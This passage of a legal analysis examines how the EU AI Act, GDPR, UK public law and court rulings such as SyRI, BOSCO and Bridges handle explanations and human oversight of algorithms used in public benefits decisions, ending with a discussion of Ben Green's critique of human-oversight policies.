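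The ban on self-learning criteria comes from the wording of one directive, so it does not automatically apply to benefits decisions. The right to an effective remedy comes from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and covers many more decisions. A claimant could rely on that right when a benefits office applies EU law and can't say why its software selected her.

### Two articles of the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the supplier, to design such a system so that reviewers can understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, and interpret and override its output. Reviewers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on that output. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to choose reviewers with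 the necessary competence, training and authority.

The supplier gives this information to the office and its staff. Tools for interpreting the output might show that the system puts too much weight on one feature. Article 13 requires instructions that, where appropriate, describe how the system performs for particular groups, which could alert the office to unequal error rates. But Article 14 does not require anyone to give an official the woman's payslip.

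*Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if the software did not decide alone. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects the person and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

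The main elements of a refusal should include the income the office relied on, so the woman could spot the false figure. If her letter was missing from them, she could point that out too. She would also learn that a model had played a part. Article 86 doesn't require the deployer to tell her the model's error rates for each group or what it was trained to predict.

An office that hides the score from its officials might argue that Article 86 does not apply, because the officials base their refusals on payslips and the law. The claimant could answer that nobody would have asked for her payslip without the score. The wording allows both arguments, so hiding the score to prevent over-reliance could deprive claimants of an explanation.

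The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, affects the two articles differently. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the new dates:

| | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, for uses such as benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
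| Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

People have formally had the right to an explanation since August 2026, more than a year before suppliers must make their systems fit for oversight. The right may have no practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that defines them. An office could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

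The Act also exempts high-risk systems that an office put into service before the postponed rules start to apply, until the office significantly changes their design. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers the whole Act except its rules on prohibited practices, so it appears to include Article 86. A claimant who wants an explanation from a benefits office today would have a stronger case under the GDPR if she could show that the score had effectively decided her claim.

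Article 77 is more promising for finding errors that affect one group. It lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documents about a high-risk system from the authority that enforces the Act. If the documents aren't enough to tell whether the system discriminates, the body can ask that authority to organise a technical test.

### Access to the system in Dutch and Spanish courts

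National courts have also had to decide what to do when a government won't show how its software works. The Dutch system SyRI combined data from several public bodies to identify people at higher risk of committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, saying that people might otherwise adapt their behaviour. It did not tell people that SyRI had reported them as a risk.

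In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court could not check how the model worked or whether the safeguards against discrimination were adequate, partly because the law did not require the government to disclose enough. The court held this secrecy against the government, so it did not need to find a wrong score. The judgment did not order the government to publish the model.

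Spain's Supreme Court went further on access in September 2025, when it ordered the government to provide the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a non-profit that campaigns for public transparency, had asked for the code, and lower courts had refused. The Supreme Court did not accept intellectual property or security as sufficient reasons for secrecy.

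BOSCO applies fixed eligibility rules and does not learn from past cases, so its source code should show whether a programmer left out an exception in the law. Civio had already concluded from technical documents and test results that the program refused some people who were entitled to the discount. Many governments could publish such documents without releasing any code, and in this case they were enough to expose a mistake.

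Source code would reveal less about a machine-learning model. Rotterdam's code alone would not have shown how few young people were in its training data, and someone looking for a wrong training target would need to know how officials labelled past cases. A court that wants to expose those errors has to order access to the trained model and information about its data, as well as the code.

### Reasons in UK public law

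British courts have never recognised a general duty on public bodies to give reasons, but fairness or a specific statute often requires them. Benefit claimants can usually ask for a written statement of reasons. The House of Lords held in *South Buckinghamshire District Council v Porter* (2004), a planning case, that when a public body must give reasons, they must be intelligible and adequate. They can be short, but the reader must be able to understand why the body decided as it did on the main disputed issues.

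Here the official explains the decision to the claimant. If the statement gives the woman's income as £2,100, she can see that the figure is wrong. If she has told the office about her letter, the statement should also cover that. She won't learn from the statement that a model flagged her claim because of two house moves, let alone that the model has the wrong target.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions. It allows more of these decisions than before, with stricter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes a significant automated decision about someone must tell them about it, let them comment on it and contest it, and arrange for a human to intervene if they ask. These steps could expose wrong data or a missing fact, because the person affected can supply information the system lacked.

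The safeguards apply only if a decision had no meaningful human involvement. The Act requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision through profiling, so an official's quick signature shouldn't be enough to avoid the safeguards. DWP's advances model probably falls outside these rules because an employee makes the decision. A claimant would then have no right under the Act to an explanation of why the model referred her.

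Equality law covers bias by race or sex, an error that neither kind of explanation would reveal. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered facial recognition software that South Wales Police used to look for wanted people in crowds. The force had never checked the software for such bias, and the supplier would not disclose its training data. The court held that the force had therefore failed in its duty to consider equality. Officers checked each match before acting on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for checking the software, and noted that people make mistakes too.

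The duty in *Bridges* requires a public body to investigate its own system, but doesn't entitle anyone to an explanation. The body can't leave the investigation to a supplier that keeps the necessary information secret. For finding unequal error rates, this duty is more useful than sending each claimant a letter that better explains the decision.

### Do oversight duties ask too much of people?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* makes the strongest criticism of laws like Article 14. Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people can't do what most of these policies expect. Reviewers defer to wrong outputs, override right ones and apply their own biases. He thinks the policies also make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty systems and by shifting blame for errors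 onto the officials who were supposed to catch them.

Much of the experimental evidence supports him. Explanations often led people to accept more of a model's advice, including advice that was wrong. Article 14 requires that reviewers be made aware of this tendency, but awareness is not known to remove it. Still, the claim that "people can't do it" is too sweeping. Staff rejected most passenger matches, and hotline workers in Allegheny County, who could check the family's records, resisted many scores that were too low. A duty of oversight is more realistic when reviewers have independent evidence and time to use it, but Article 14 does not guarantee either one.

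Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and give the public a chance to examine its case. For a benefits office, that evidence could include the share of wrong flags that officials reject in a test. This would be slower and more expensive than training staff and adding an explanation to the screen, but it would show whether the oversight works before claimants depend on it.

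Others defend explanations on grounds that do not depend on how many errors reviewers find. The UK Supreme Court set out part of this argument in *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), which concerned prisoners who wanted an oral hearing. It held that fair procedures not only improve decisions but also show respect for the people affected and spare them the sense of injustice they would feel if a public body made a decision about them without hearing them. The same reasoning supports giving the man with the undeclared £2,100 an explanation, even though he was correctly refused.

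Explanations also help people use other safeguards. The CJEU wants passengers to understand how the screening works so they can decide whether to go to court, and the GDPR's right to an explanation exists mainly so people can give their view and contest the decision. An official who must explain a decision to a claimant, a judge or a newspaper has a reason to take care over it, even if the explanation doesn't help her find a mistake.

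This reply is persuasive for Article 86 and the GDPR, where the explanation is for the person affected. It is much less persuasive for Article 14, whose stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, because treating a claimant with respect doesn't show that the reviewer can catch errors in her case. Respect for the claimant also doesn't excuse an unfaithful explanation. The operator refused the customer in Austria a €10 contract, but the explanation she received implied that she had good credit, so she didn't learn the truth or get anything she could usefully contest.
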